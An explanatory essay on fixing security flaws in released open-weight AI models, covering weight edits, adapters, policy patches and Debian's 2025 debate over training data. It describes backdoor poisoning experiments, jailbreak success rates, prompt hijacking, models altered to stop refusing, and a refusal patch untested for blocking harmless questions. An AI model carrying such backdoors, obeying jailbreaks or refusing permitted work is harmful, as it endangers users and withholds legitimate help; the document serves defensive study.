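# Fixing security flaws in released AI models: weight patches, retraining, and who can verify the fix

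## What a released model contains and how it can be repaired

An AI model that writes text or sorts images consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. A training program sets the weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the arithmetic and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. For a language model, the examples are mostly web pages, books and computer code. The program cuts these into short pieces called tokens and trains the model to predict the next one. Producing a model therefore involves the training data, which is the collection of examples; the training code, which includes the programs that gathered and filtered the examples as well as the one that adjusted the weights; and the final weights.

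An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. The download usually contains the weights, a short file describing how they fit together, and the table for splitting text into tokens. It usually leaves out the training data, and often the training code. The organisation that trained and released the model is its original author, and anyone who runs, modifies or redistributes it is a downstream user.

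In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because GPT-4o runs only on its own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can release an improved version, but every existing copy of the old one will keep working.

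People disagree about how much of a model its author should release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires the weights, the complete training code and "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This is less than the data itself, and an author may withhold data that the law forbids sharing, such as medical records. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not because they had missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both.

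### Source code, binary and weights

Programmers can compare a model's weights to a compiled program. A programmer writes source code, which other people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but hardly anyone can read. Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet*, compares source code to training data, the compiler to the neural network, and the compiled program to the model. On this view, weights are a kind of binary, and someone who has only the weights is as limited as someone who has only a compiled program. A 2025 proposal in the Debian project, which assembles a free operating system, bases its security argument on this comparison.

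A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes when each weight is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. Reading one weight per second without stopping would take a person about 220 years, and they would learn very little, because nothing in the file marks which weights belong to which ability.

The comparison between weights and a compiled binary is weaker for modification. In a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, mb (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, mocked the idea that people should be content with a finished model, saying one might as well tell them to just use the binary. A reader posting as kleptog answered that a binary can only be run, whereas weights can be used to make new models, and that most people do better to adapt an existing model than to rebuild one at great expense. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing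 models, lists more than 8,000 under the word "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The word describes a model that somebody has altered so that it stops refusing requests. These models support kleptog's point, because removing refusals is a large change of behaviour that does not require the original training data.

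Another reader, taladar, replied that even experts struggle to deliberately correct a particular fault in a model or find out why it behaved as it did. I do not think the two comments conflict, because it is easy to change a model's behavior broadly by adjusting its weights but hard to make a precise correction.

In *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a mailing-list thread about Debian's free software guidelines, a Debian developer accepts that weights are enough for some modifications but doubts that they are enough for all. The developer's more basic objection is that source code also lets people see how something was made and what choices went into it, and weights don't.

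The Open Source Initiative argues that training data is not source code. It reasons that people wrote the Linux kernel line by line and anyone can rebuild the same binary from the same source, whereas the makers of a language model have trouble repeating their own training run. Yet its answer to how to fix a buggy AI system lists the software that prepared the data, the training software, the weights, and all the training data that the law allows the author to share. So whether or not training data counts as source code, anyone who wants to make more than superficial repairs to a model will want the data.

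### What counts as a security flaw

A security flaw in a model is behaviour that an attacker can exploit, or that exposes people to harm, even when all the software around the model works as intended.

The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. Researchers at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute deliberately planted backdoors in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They took the openings of ordinary documents, added a made-up keyword and several hundred random tokens to each, and mixed these documents into the training data. The trained models wrote normally until the keyword appeared and then produced gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but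 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Gibberish is a mild harm, and Anthropic leaves open whether the same small number of documents could plant a more harmful behaviour.

Models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or framing a request so that a model answers what its training taught it to refuse. Few models resist every jailbreak. When testers at NIST, the US standards agency, applied a common one, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for US reference models. An open-weight model can still resist some attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 against hijacking, a related attack in which malicious instructions divert a model from the user's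 task. None of the publicly available attacks worked, although closed US models withstood more rounds of tailored attack.

A model can also write insecure code. For example, a programmer might ask for a login page and get one that inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command, which lets the visitor run commands of their own. The damage then appears in somebody else's software, perhaps months later. An attacker can make this behaviour depend on a trigger. Anthropic notes that researchers can reliably measure such a backdoor only after fine-tuning the model to write code, so a check on the model before that fine-tuning could miss it.

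The remaining case is private data that the model has memorised. If a web page in the training data gave a person's name beside a home address, the model may give the address to anyone who prompts it with the name.

Some security flaws are in the software that loads a model rather than in its weights. Researchers at the security firm F5 warn in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that model files have often circulated in a format called Pickle, which can run arbitrary code as soon as a user opens the file. An attacker can exploit this even if the weights are sound and the model behaves normally. The remedy is a safer file format or a corrected loader, which programmers can read and check like any other software fix.

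### The possible repairs

There are seven broad remedies for a flaw in the weights. The sizes below are for a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each.

| Repair | What the repairer needs | What users download |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | Another model without the flaw | About 14 GB |
| Full retraining | Corrected training data, training code, computing power for the whole run | About 14 GB |
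| Fine-tuning | The weights and a small new set of examples | About 14 GB if all the weights change |
| Direct edit of the weights | The weights, the input to correct, and the place to change | About 30 KB as a recipe, 14 GB as a finished file |
| Adapter | The weights and new examples | Roughly 5 to 80 MB |
| Policy patch | The weights, a set of prompts, and a safer model to imitate | About 0.4 MB |
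| Filter outside the model | No access to the weights | A separate program |

Replacing a model with a newer one is the easiest option for the person installing it, but the newer model may still have the same flaws. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 that worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

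Full retraining means training the model again from the start on corrected data. It is the only remedy on the list that removes the cause, because the backdoor never forms if the 250 poisoned documents are left out. But someone must first find those documents, and the training data is much larger than the model. Anthropic used 20 tokens of text for every weight, which for 7 billion weights comes to 140 billion tokens, or several hundred gigabytes. Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly, so the new model will differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the flaw.

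Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, new set of examples. Downstream users rely on it because it needs none of the original data. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Further fine-tuning can also undo a repair that the model's original developer made by fine-tuning.

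A direct edit computes new values for a few weights without further training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a widely used method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, as the model ran, then restored one internal state at a time to see which restoration recovered the right answer, Seattle. The decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. They then rewrote one matrix (a rectangular table of weights) in one of those layers so that the model answered Paris instead. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The method is difficult to apply to a backdoor because it has to start from a known input, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

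Fine-tuning and direct edits both produce a weight patch, a fix that consists of changed weights with no change to training data that others could inspect. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the software applies on top of the released file without changing it, so deleting the adapter restores the original model. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found that an adapter with 2.5 million weights slowed Llama-2-7B by 22.5 per cent, and one with 40 million weights slowed it by 24 per cent.

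The policy patch from the same researchers is smaller still. It is a short learned prefix that the software places before every input, made up of 50 positions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.2 million numbers in all. It adds 2.5 per cent to the running time. The patch imitates a safer model, which may belong to a different family, and the repairer needs only that model's written answers.

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to keep such controls because retraining can lag behind new attacks and a filter is quick to update. Filters protect a company's customers well enough, but anyone who holds the weights can switch them off.

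### A weight edit worked by hand

The arithmetic of a direct edit fits on a few lines. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights W form a square table with (1, 0) in the top row and (0, 1) in the bottom row. To find an output, multiply each row by the input, entry by entry, and add. This W returns whatever goes in. Now suppose that the input k = (1, 1) is the flawed case: it yields (1, 1), and the output should be y = (1, −1). The smallest change to W that repairs it is

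W′ = W + (y − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The error, y − Wk, is (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (0, −2), and the divisor, kᵀk, is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Multiplying the error by kᵀ gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−2, −2), and dividing by 2 gives (0, 0) and (−1, −1). Adding this to W gives W′, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two of the four weights change, each by 1.

"Smallest" means that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible, here 2. Other edits also repair k. For example, changing only the bottom-right weight, from 1 to −1, gives a sum of 4. The outputs compare as follows.

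| Input | Before | After the smallest edit | After changing only the bottom-right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Both edits make the intended repair, but they cause different damage. The smallest edit preserves the output for (1, −1) but changes the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the repair was not meant to affect. The output for any input x shifts by the error times (k · x)/(k · k), which measures how much x overlaps with k. This fraction is zero for (1, −1) and one half for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the latter two each receive half the correction. Because W′ ignores the second number of its input, three of the four inputs now give the same output and the fourth gives zero.

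ROME uses the same formula with one refinement, taken from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a study of image generators. Meng and colleagues estimated which inputs are common from Wikipedia text, and the refinement picks the edit that disturbs those inputs least. Suppose (1, 0) turns up four times for every (0, 1). The bottom row of the edited table then becomes (−0.4, −0.6). The input (1, 0) shifts by only 0.4, but (0, 1) shifts by 1.6, and (1, −1), which had escaped before, shifts by 1.2. The refinement lowers the total disturbance to ordinary text but pushes much of what remains onto rare inputs, where a tester is less likely to look. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) describes an edit as adding something to what the layer returns, not replacing a stored answer.

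Nobody can draw up the table of inputs for a real model. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix that such an edit changes has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. The edit itself is two lists totaling 15,104 numbers, or about 30 kilobytes. Multiplied out, it changes about 45 million weights, most of them by tiny amounts. A reader can't tell from either form which inputs will now produce different outputs.

People have to run an edited model to find the edit's side effects, and the usual tests may miss them. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten ROME edits to Llama3-8B, each meant to change a single fact. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about the model's attitudes showed almost no shift. But when the researchers compared longer answers from the two versions, the edited model kept bringing up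 Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the Albanian capital, which explains the geographical references, but nobody has a comparable explanation for the ethical shift.

Adapters, too, can change answers they were not meant to change. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used adapters to teach four open-weight models false facts, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked about linked facts that the models had previously answered correctly. Across some 139,000 pairs of altered and linked facts, about 36 per cent of the linked answers became wrong. A few of these may be changes of wording, because the test accepts only the expected name or a known alias. The share was nearly as high where the names looked nothing alike,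 so confusion between similar names is not the main cause. In all four models, answers about frequently mentioned things became wrong more often than answers about obscure ones, although a tester might assume they were the safest.

Repairs also accumulate in a model's weights. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a careful check of repairs for memorised text. The researchers applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B in sequence, without restoring the original weights between edits, and repeated this in three different orders. After 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits, they tested whether the earlier repairs still held and whether the model's general performance had suffered.

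## Debian's 2025 proposal and its security argument

Debian is a volunteer project whose operating system consists of many thousands of software packages. A package must meet the project's Free Software Guidelines to enter the main section of the archive, and the second guideline requires source code.

In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, asked the project to decide how that requirement applies to AI models. Debian settles such questions by general resolution, a vote open to all of its roughly one thousand developers. Under the text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model with a free licence but without its original training data or training program would have failed the guidelines and could not have gone into main. Zhou left open whether it could go into non-free, the section for software that does not meet the guidelines. Eight developers, including Pappacoda, seconded the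 proposal, and the formal discussion began on 21 April.

Zhou had raised the issue on a Debian mailing list in 2018, without result. In *Bits from /me* (May 2019), Zhou circulated a draft policy that sorted trained models into free, non-free and "ToxicCandy". According to the definition Hutchings (2019) quoted in reply, a ToxicCandy model has a free software licence but was trained on an unknown or non-free dataset. Hutchings pointed out that the draft also counted every model trained on such data as non-free, and asked whether one category was part of the other. In *Concern for* (2019), another developer objected that the policy would push mozc, a popular program for typing Japanese, out of main.

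In 2019 Zhou treated hidden training data purely as a question of software freedom. The draft's security warning was that an attacker can steer a neural network by making small, carefully designed changes to its input. Zhou wanted developers to discuss any package that used a model to check a user's identity, run commands or move machinery. The 2025 proposal added the argument that missing training data is itself a security problem. Zhou's main idea hardly changed in between. In a message quoted in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), Zhou still called ToxicCandy the most important concept in the policy. In *need your help on the AI-DFSG general resolution prepration* (2025), Zhou asked for comments on a draft resolution, including on whether a proposal had to be neutral, since this one plainly leaned to one side.

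### The four claims in Rationale 4

Debian publishes the proposal with an appendix of five rationales. In the fourth, on safety, security, bias and ethics, Zhou writes that without the original training data or training software, security patching means either a "binary diff on the AI model file" or replacing the old model with a new one. A binary diff records the bytes that differ between two versions of a file, so for a model it is a weight patch. Zhou adds, "Nobody [except] the original author can understand the security update".

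Zhou then describes two situations that call for a patch. In one, a model produces harmful content, such as discrimination against a group. In the other, a model takes part in decisions with real-world effects, so a fault in it becomes a security risk. Zhou argues that in both cases only the original author, and not a distributor such as Debian, can patch the model at the fundamental level. Zhou adds that AI models do not yet have a CVE system, the public register that gives each software vulnerability a number.

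This comes to four claims:

1. Without the training data or training program, a security fix is either a weight patch or a replacement model.
2. Only the original author can understand such a fix.
3. Only the original author can repair the model at the fundamental level.
4. AI models have no CVE system.

The claim about the form of a fix is nearly right. Adapters and policy patches come as separate files, but they also consist of learned numbers and are no easier to read than a weight patch. A filter written as ordinary code is an exception. Zhou does not mention filters, perhaps because they leave the flaw in the model.

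Outsiders cannot read a weight patch because of what weights are, but the claim that the original author can is much less certain. An author knows which examples went into a repair, which is useful, but not necessarily which answers the repair changed. The researchers who edited ten facts in Llama3-8B made every edit themselves and still could not explain why the model became more willing to justify harm.

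Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "fundamental" means. In the first rationale, Zhou accepts that people can fine-tune a language model with an adapter without the original data, but says they cannot, for example, add a language to the table that splits text into tokens, change how much text the model can take in at once, or improve its architecture. The fifth rationale has an example closer to security. If copyrighted text has got into the training data by accident, deleting it from the data is simple, but removing its influence from the finished weights is hard. The same is true of a poisoned document. If a fundamental repair means training again on corrected data, the claim is true almost by definition and of little use to downstream users, who need to know whether repairs that start from the weights can remove a flaw as thoroughly as retraining would. The claim also fails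 for original authors who have thrown the data away, since they are in the same position as everybody else.

The missing register is a separate complaint. It would be just as missing if every author published all their data.

### Whether weights can be source code

Most of the mailing-list debate was about the phrase "preferred form of modification". Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and Debian developer, pointed out in the proposal's thread that the phrase comes from the GPL, a widely used free software licence, and that Debian's own guidelines refer only to source code. In practice, Debian applies the GPL's stricter standard. For example, web programmers often convert a JavaScript program to a compact, unreadable form before publishing it, and Debian requires the readable version as well.

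Zhou, like Pappacoda, treated training data as a model's source code. Hartman (2025), in *Proposal Alternative*, disagreed, drawing on a year's experience with language models. Training costs so much that people often prefer to modify the model itself, and Hartman did not believe that developers who had the original data would choose to start from it. Hartman compared fine-tuning all the weights to changing a running Smalltalk system and saving its new state, which is how Smalltalk programmers normally work. Hartman also compared an adapter to a patch file, a form of change that the guidelines already allow.

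Hartman drafted a rival option on this basis. A package could enter main with the model's training data, with a base model and the data used to fine-tune it, or in some cases with a model and tools for further training, provided that its developers had modified the model that way themselves. If they withheld a better form for modifying it, the package would fail. The test applies to whoever wrote the packaged software, so a small project that fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model could pass by publishing its own training examples, even if the base model's data stayed secret. This considerably limits security fixes. A maintainer could correct a flaw introduced by the fine-tuning, but for a flaw in the base model, Hartman's text offers the option of switching to another base model, the wholesale replacement that Zhou complained of.

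Thorsten Glaser took the opposite position in *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). For a model to be included in Debian's main archive, Glaser wanted every work used in training to be available, open to audit and under a free licence, and all the training software to be in main too. Debian would either train the model while building the package, or somebody would have to be able to rebuild it separately from the same sources. The two models could differ in some bits if they were "effectively identical", which Glaser compared to two compiled copies of a C program that differ in an embedded date. The comparison understates the difficulty, because an expert can tell that a date does not affect what a program does, but nobody can yet tell whether the differences between two large sets of weights affect what a model does.

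Zacchiroli tried to find common ground in a later exchange. Most people who modify big models will start from the weights, but the most general way to modify a model requires the full dataset and training pipeline, and some changes are impossible without them. Zacchiroli suggested that models may be the first case in which one file has several kinds of source code, which different users prefer for different purposes. This seems the best account of the dispute. It also explains why Hartman's point, though largely correct, does not answer Rationale 4. His point concerns what people usually do with a model, and removing a backdoor is an unusual task that only a small minority need to do.

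### What Debian could do with the data

Zacchiroli accepted that even with the training data, Debian, like most other projects, would not have the resources to retrain big models. Zhou also conceded, in the published appendix on consequences, that free software communities cannot easily train large models and that almost no existing model useful enough for users would get into main. Zhou thought users would not suffer much, since they already download models from elsewhere.

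The obstacle is size, though it does not affect every model. Pappacoda compared the 40 GB dataset behind GPT-2, an early language model, with Debian's largest package, which is 1 GB. But one project had trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 20 minutes, and TinyStories, a set of simple stories for training small models, takes up about 2 GB. Some larger models also have public data. The DebConf talk *apt install lucie from source* (2025) presented LUCIE-7B as a good fit for Debian because its makers had released the weights, the training code and the full dataset under free licences. A model like that would satisfy Zhou's rule, although Debian would still have to find the computing power to rebuild it.

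Russ Allbery, a long-standing Debian developer, found it "pleasingly ideologically coherent" to treat weights as a binary and data as source, but listed practical problems. The data is large, training runs are hard to repeat exactly, authors may not have kept their data, and confirming that it is the right data requires a rebuild that takes a lot of computing. Allbery also doubted that people often want to change training data to fix a bug and then "recompile". As the maintainer of gnubg, a backgammon program, Allbery had frequently patched the ordinary code but had never thought of changing the training data to fix a bug.

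gnubg became the test case. It has been in Debian since 2001, and it chooses its moves with a neural network of less than 1 MiB, which it loads from a file of numbers. In a 2018 discussion, Allbery (2018) called that file the preferred form of modification, because the program's authors had nothing more themselves and would either train the network further or start a new one. In April 2025 Allbery was no longer sure. "I packaged gnubg for years and never included the training data", Allbery wrote, and nobody had complained, but that might not have been a defensible position. Allbery also suspected that no source for the network existed anywhere.

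Zacchiroli had already found the network's training program and data. The program was available under the GPL. The data was also available, and came to about 80 MiB according to figures quoted in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* (Smedegaard, 2025), but nobody had attached a licence to it. Some of the links reached Zacchiroli only by private mail. The network is small enough for a floppy disk, but Zacchiroli, a professor of computer science, could not get the training to run without a good deal more work. The first hurdle was that the code was written for Python 2, which modern Debian no longer supports. Published data is of little use for repairs unless somebody also keeps the training program running.

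Vernon (2025) asked what the preferred form is in the same case if the authors would start from scratch whenever they needed a new network. Rationale 4 contains an answer, at least for gnubg. Starting from scratch is a practical repair when the network is tiny, and anyone can do it.

### Allbery's doubts about retraining

Allbery nevertheless thought that training data mattered for security. In a message to the proposal's thread, Allbery gave the example of a company that trains its model to speak well of its own products, or those of whoever pays. Allbery argued that such tampering is never easy to find, but that finding it is at least possible with the training data, and people will build tools for it. Without the data, finding it would require reverse engineering the model. For smaller models, someone who found the offending examples could also remove them and rebuild the model.

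Matthias Urlichs raised a harder case, a language model for home automation. Debian's machines will not be able to reproduce a large network, so its users mostly have to trust the publisher. That does little harm with a backgammon engine, but Urlichs asked how he could be sure that a home automation model had no "Open Sesame" backdoor that would unlock the house. Allbery replied that this was a known attack and cited a 2022 proof that a backdoor can be undetectable. Debian could get some protection by retraining the model from the published data and shipping its own version instead of the author's, but Allbery had two doubts about that.

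One was that shipping a rebuilt model would require more of Debian than verifying the original. To verify a model, Debian would only have to rebuild it closely enough to compare the two. If it shipped the rebuilt model, any mistake Debian made in training would reach its users.

The other doubt was that an attacker might hide the backdoor in the training data, particularly if the dataset is large. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A team that retrained on the full dataset without finding such documents would plant the backdoor again. Retraining does protect against an author who tampers with the weights after training, or who publishes a different dataset from the one used.

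Zacchiroli argued that the proposal itself would make security worse. If Debian barred these models from main, maintainers would either give up their packages or patch the programs to download the models on first use, and users would end up with the same models. Zhou correctly regarded such downloads as ordinary practice, but this means that the proposal would have kept unrepairable models out of Debian's archive without keeping them off users' computers.

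### The Open Source Initiative's definition

Debian had an alternative in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which requires a description of the training data instead of the data itself. Version 1.0 came out on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). According to JD Supra's *Opening up about AI*, the description must include an account of all the data used, a list of the public data and where to obtain it, and a similar list for data supplied by third parties. A writer on All Things Open explains that exceptions in European copyright law let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, so a duty to publish the data could force developers to break the law.

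The organisation responds to the security objection in its answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It says that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and that the definition makes full reproducibility possible without requiring it.

In *Proposal Alternative*, Mahinovs (2025) suggested that Debian simply endorse this definition, and then wrote a ballot option along the same lines. Mahinovs's *Draft* (2025) treats the description of the data as the real source code and the data itself as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler leaves behind. Models too expensive to reproduce would also have to come with a way to modify them. A developer in the October 2024 thread had already called the Open Source Initiative's approach a substantial weakening of Debian's guidelines.

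A description of training data is much less useful for repairs than the data itself. An earlier draft of the definition, set out in the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, required enough detail to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Similar data is enough to build a comparable model, but a backdoor comes from particular documents, and nobody can search a description for them. A team could download and search the listed public sources if they are still online and unchanged. Otherwise it would have to gather its own data and train a new model, which might well lack the flaw, but the team would never learn what caused it. Under Zhou's Rationale 3, such a model imitates the original without reproducing it, and in the terms of Rationale 4 it is a replacement.

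### The withdrawal and what followed

Zhou had withdrawn the proposal by 8 May 2025, less than three weeks after the discussion opened. In *withdrawing Proposal A -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Zhou wrote that the community was not ready to vote, that people who disagreed had had too little time to write their own options, and that a ballot without those options would be less convincing.

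Nobody knew which packages the rule would remove, either. Simon McVittie, who posts as smcv, had asked about this at the start, when Debian was in the final freeze before a new release, and whether packages would have to leave main at once. Allbery thought that models already in main seemed to break Debian's existing rule, that the project had accepted anything labelled with a free licence, and that it needed a list of affected packages and a plan. Zhou sketched a program to make the list by scanning the whole archive and flagging files for a person to inspect. It would flag data files with more than 1,000 numbers and binary files that might hold arrays of numbers.

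Most people assumed that the makers of trained models had acted in good faith, and Zhou also promised to demonstrate what would follow if they had not. Zhou planned to plant a backdoor in a toy network on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, using software and data already in main. Zhou would then see how those who considered the weights the preferred form of modification would fix the network by modifying the weights. This would directly test the claim about fundamental repair, though only on a toy model.

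The rival options were dropped too. Hartman, whose option had too few seconders, withdrew it to prevent an accidental vote, and regretted that "we as a community were not ready". Mahinovs proposed bringing the question back with all the options after more research, and hoped that courts would meanwhile rule on whether training on copyrighted works is lawful.

Debian has not voted on it since. Pappacoda still presented it as an open question in November 2025. In February 2026 Glaser resubmitted the stricter counter-proposal in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), but that discussion was about whether people may use AI to write their contributions to Debian. The project voted on that subject from 15 to 28 August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won out of eight options. That option neither endorses nor forbids AI tools and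 holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. None of the eight options set a rule on training data for the models that Debian packages. Zhou's resolution was still under "Withdrawn" in Debian's list of votes after that ballot.

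## Two repairs made without the original training data

Several teams have repaired released models without the original training data, and their repairs provide a test of Zhou's claim that only the original author can repair a model at the fundamental level. Two of these repairs come with enough measurements to judge. Researchers at IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute built the policy patch, a short learned prefix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, changed the weights. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove political censorship.

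### How the policy patch works

A language model works on lists of numbers, one for each token of the prompt. The policy patch is 50 more lists, which the software running the model inserts ahead of the user's text. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, the patch contains 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003 per cent of the number of weights in the model. The model processes the lists like the first 50 tokens of a prompt, but they correspond to no words, so nobody could type them or learn anything by reading them.

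Arif and colleagues designed the method for a vendor whose model has a known fault and whose next major release is not due for some time. The vendor needs a set of prompts that trigger the fault and a safer model to copy, which may be a competitor's product available only over the internet.

Training has two stages, and the model's own weights stay fixed in both. In the first, the training program adjusts the 204,800 numbers until the flawed model, with the prefix in place, gives a high probability to the safer model's answers. The second stage, direct preference optimization, works with pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the flawed model. For each pair the program computes

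r = log(p⁺(safe) / p(safe)) − log(p⁺(unsafe) / p(unsafe))

Here p is the probability that the unpatched model gives an answer, and p⁺ is the probability with the patch. The program then tries to reduce −log σ(βr), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly r affects the score. A patch that changes nothing has r = 0 and scores 0.693. One that doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one has r = 1.39 and scores 0.626.

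Both stages were necessary. After the first stage, the model wrote fluently but preferred the safe answer in only about half the pairs, no better than chance. Preference training alone made the answers less toxic but ruined the prose. When the researchers started from random numbers, 34 per cent of the test prompts produced no toxic answer, compared with 82 per cent when they started from the numbers for a short written instruction to be safe.

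Patching Llama-2-7B took 1,079 training examples and about 1.7 hours on one graphics processor. The patch needed so little data and computing time partly because it copied a safer model that somebody else had already trained, using 24,576 pairs of answers and about 96 processor-hours.

### What the patch fixed

The toxicity test used 120 sentence openings that language models tend to continue offensively. The researchers had each model write 25 continuations of each opening and scored them with Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is. The toxic rate is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. They measured fluency with a score called perplexity (unrelated to the company), which reflects how badly another model predicts the text, so lower is better. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

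| Model | Toxic rate, unpatched | With a written instruction | With the patch | Safer model | Fluency score, before and after patch | MMLU, before and after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.67, 10.85 | 45.7%, 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.04, 14.40 | 66.0%, 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.09, 12.55 | 49.4%, 44.0% |

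The written instruction, "Generate safe responses," did little. The patch did far more, and for two of the models it beat the safer model it was trained to imitate. This was possible because the researchers asked the safer model for 25 answers to each training prompt and used the least toxic. The gains carried over to ATTAQ, a set of prompts not used in training, where the toxic rate of Llama-2-7B fell from 84.2 to 5.8 per cent.

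The side effects are uneven. Llama-3-8B's fluency score got 79 per cent worse, although Arif and colleagues describe fluency as preserved. Aya-23 lost more than 5 points on the knowledge exam, and its score on the computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 per cent.

The paper also reports three different toxic rates for the patched Llama-2-7B. The rate is 12.5 per cent in the main comparison, which used 25 continuations per prompt, and 43 per cent in an experiment on combining patches, which used the same number. A run with only 5 continuations per prompt gave 18.3 per cent, although fewer continuations should mean fewer chances to fail. The researchers may have trained a new patch each time, but they do not explain the differences. All three rates are a large improvement on 99 per cent, but none is a reliable estimate of what a user should expect.

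The prompts for gender bias were sentence openings such as "My friend likes gray color, and". Before patching, 29 to 33 per cent of the sentences written by Llama-2-7B and two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama, contained a gendered word such as "he" or "her". After patching, 1 per cent or less did. The researchers also measured how unevenly each model divided its probability between male and female words for the next token, with 0 meaning an even split. Patching barely changed this score for Vicuna-13B, from 0.45 to 0.43, while the safer model scored 0.14. The patched Vicuna-13B therefore rarely wrote gendered words, but its next-word probabilities still favoured one gender almost as strongly as before.

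In the paper's sample answers, the patched Vicuna-7B continued a sentence about a friend who likes gray by saying that the friend "is very social and outgoing", eager to learn and fond of travel. It continued a sentence about a friend who likes collecting with the same words. The patch had apparently taught the model a stock reply that contains no gendered pronoun. The fluency score could not show this because a stock reply is fluent.

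The last experiment tested responses to harmful requests. The researchers first fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions, which made them more likely to comply with any request. The fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to between 68 and 70 per cent of 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A written instruction lowered the rate to between 28 and 57 per cent, and the patch lowered it to zero in all three models.

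A model that refused every request would also score zero. The researchers measured general knowledge only for the toxicity patches, and they report no test of whether the refusal patch makes the model refuse harmless questions. The fluency scores are somewhat suspicious because the patched model and the safer model have identical scores, to four decimal places, for each of the three models. Identical scores would make sense if both returned the same refusal every time, but the printed samples differ by a few words, so the match remains unexplained.

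### Attackers, other patches and users who leave it off

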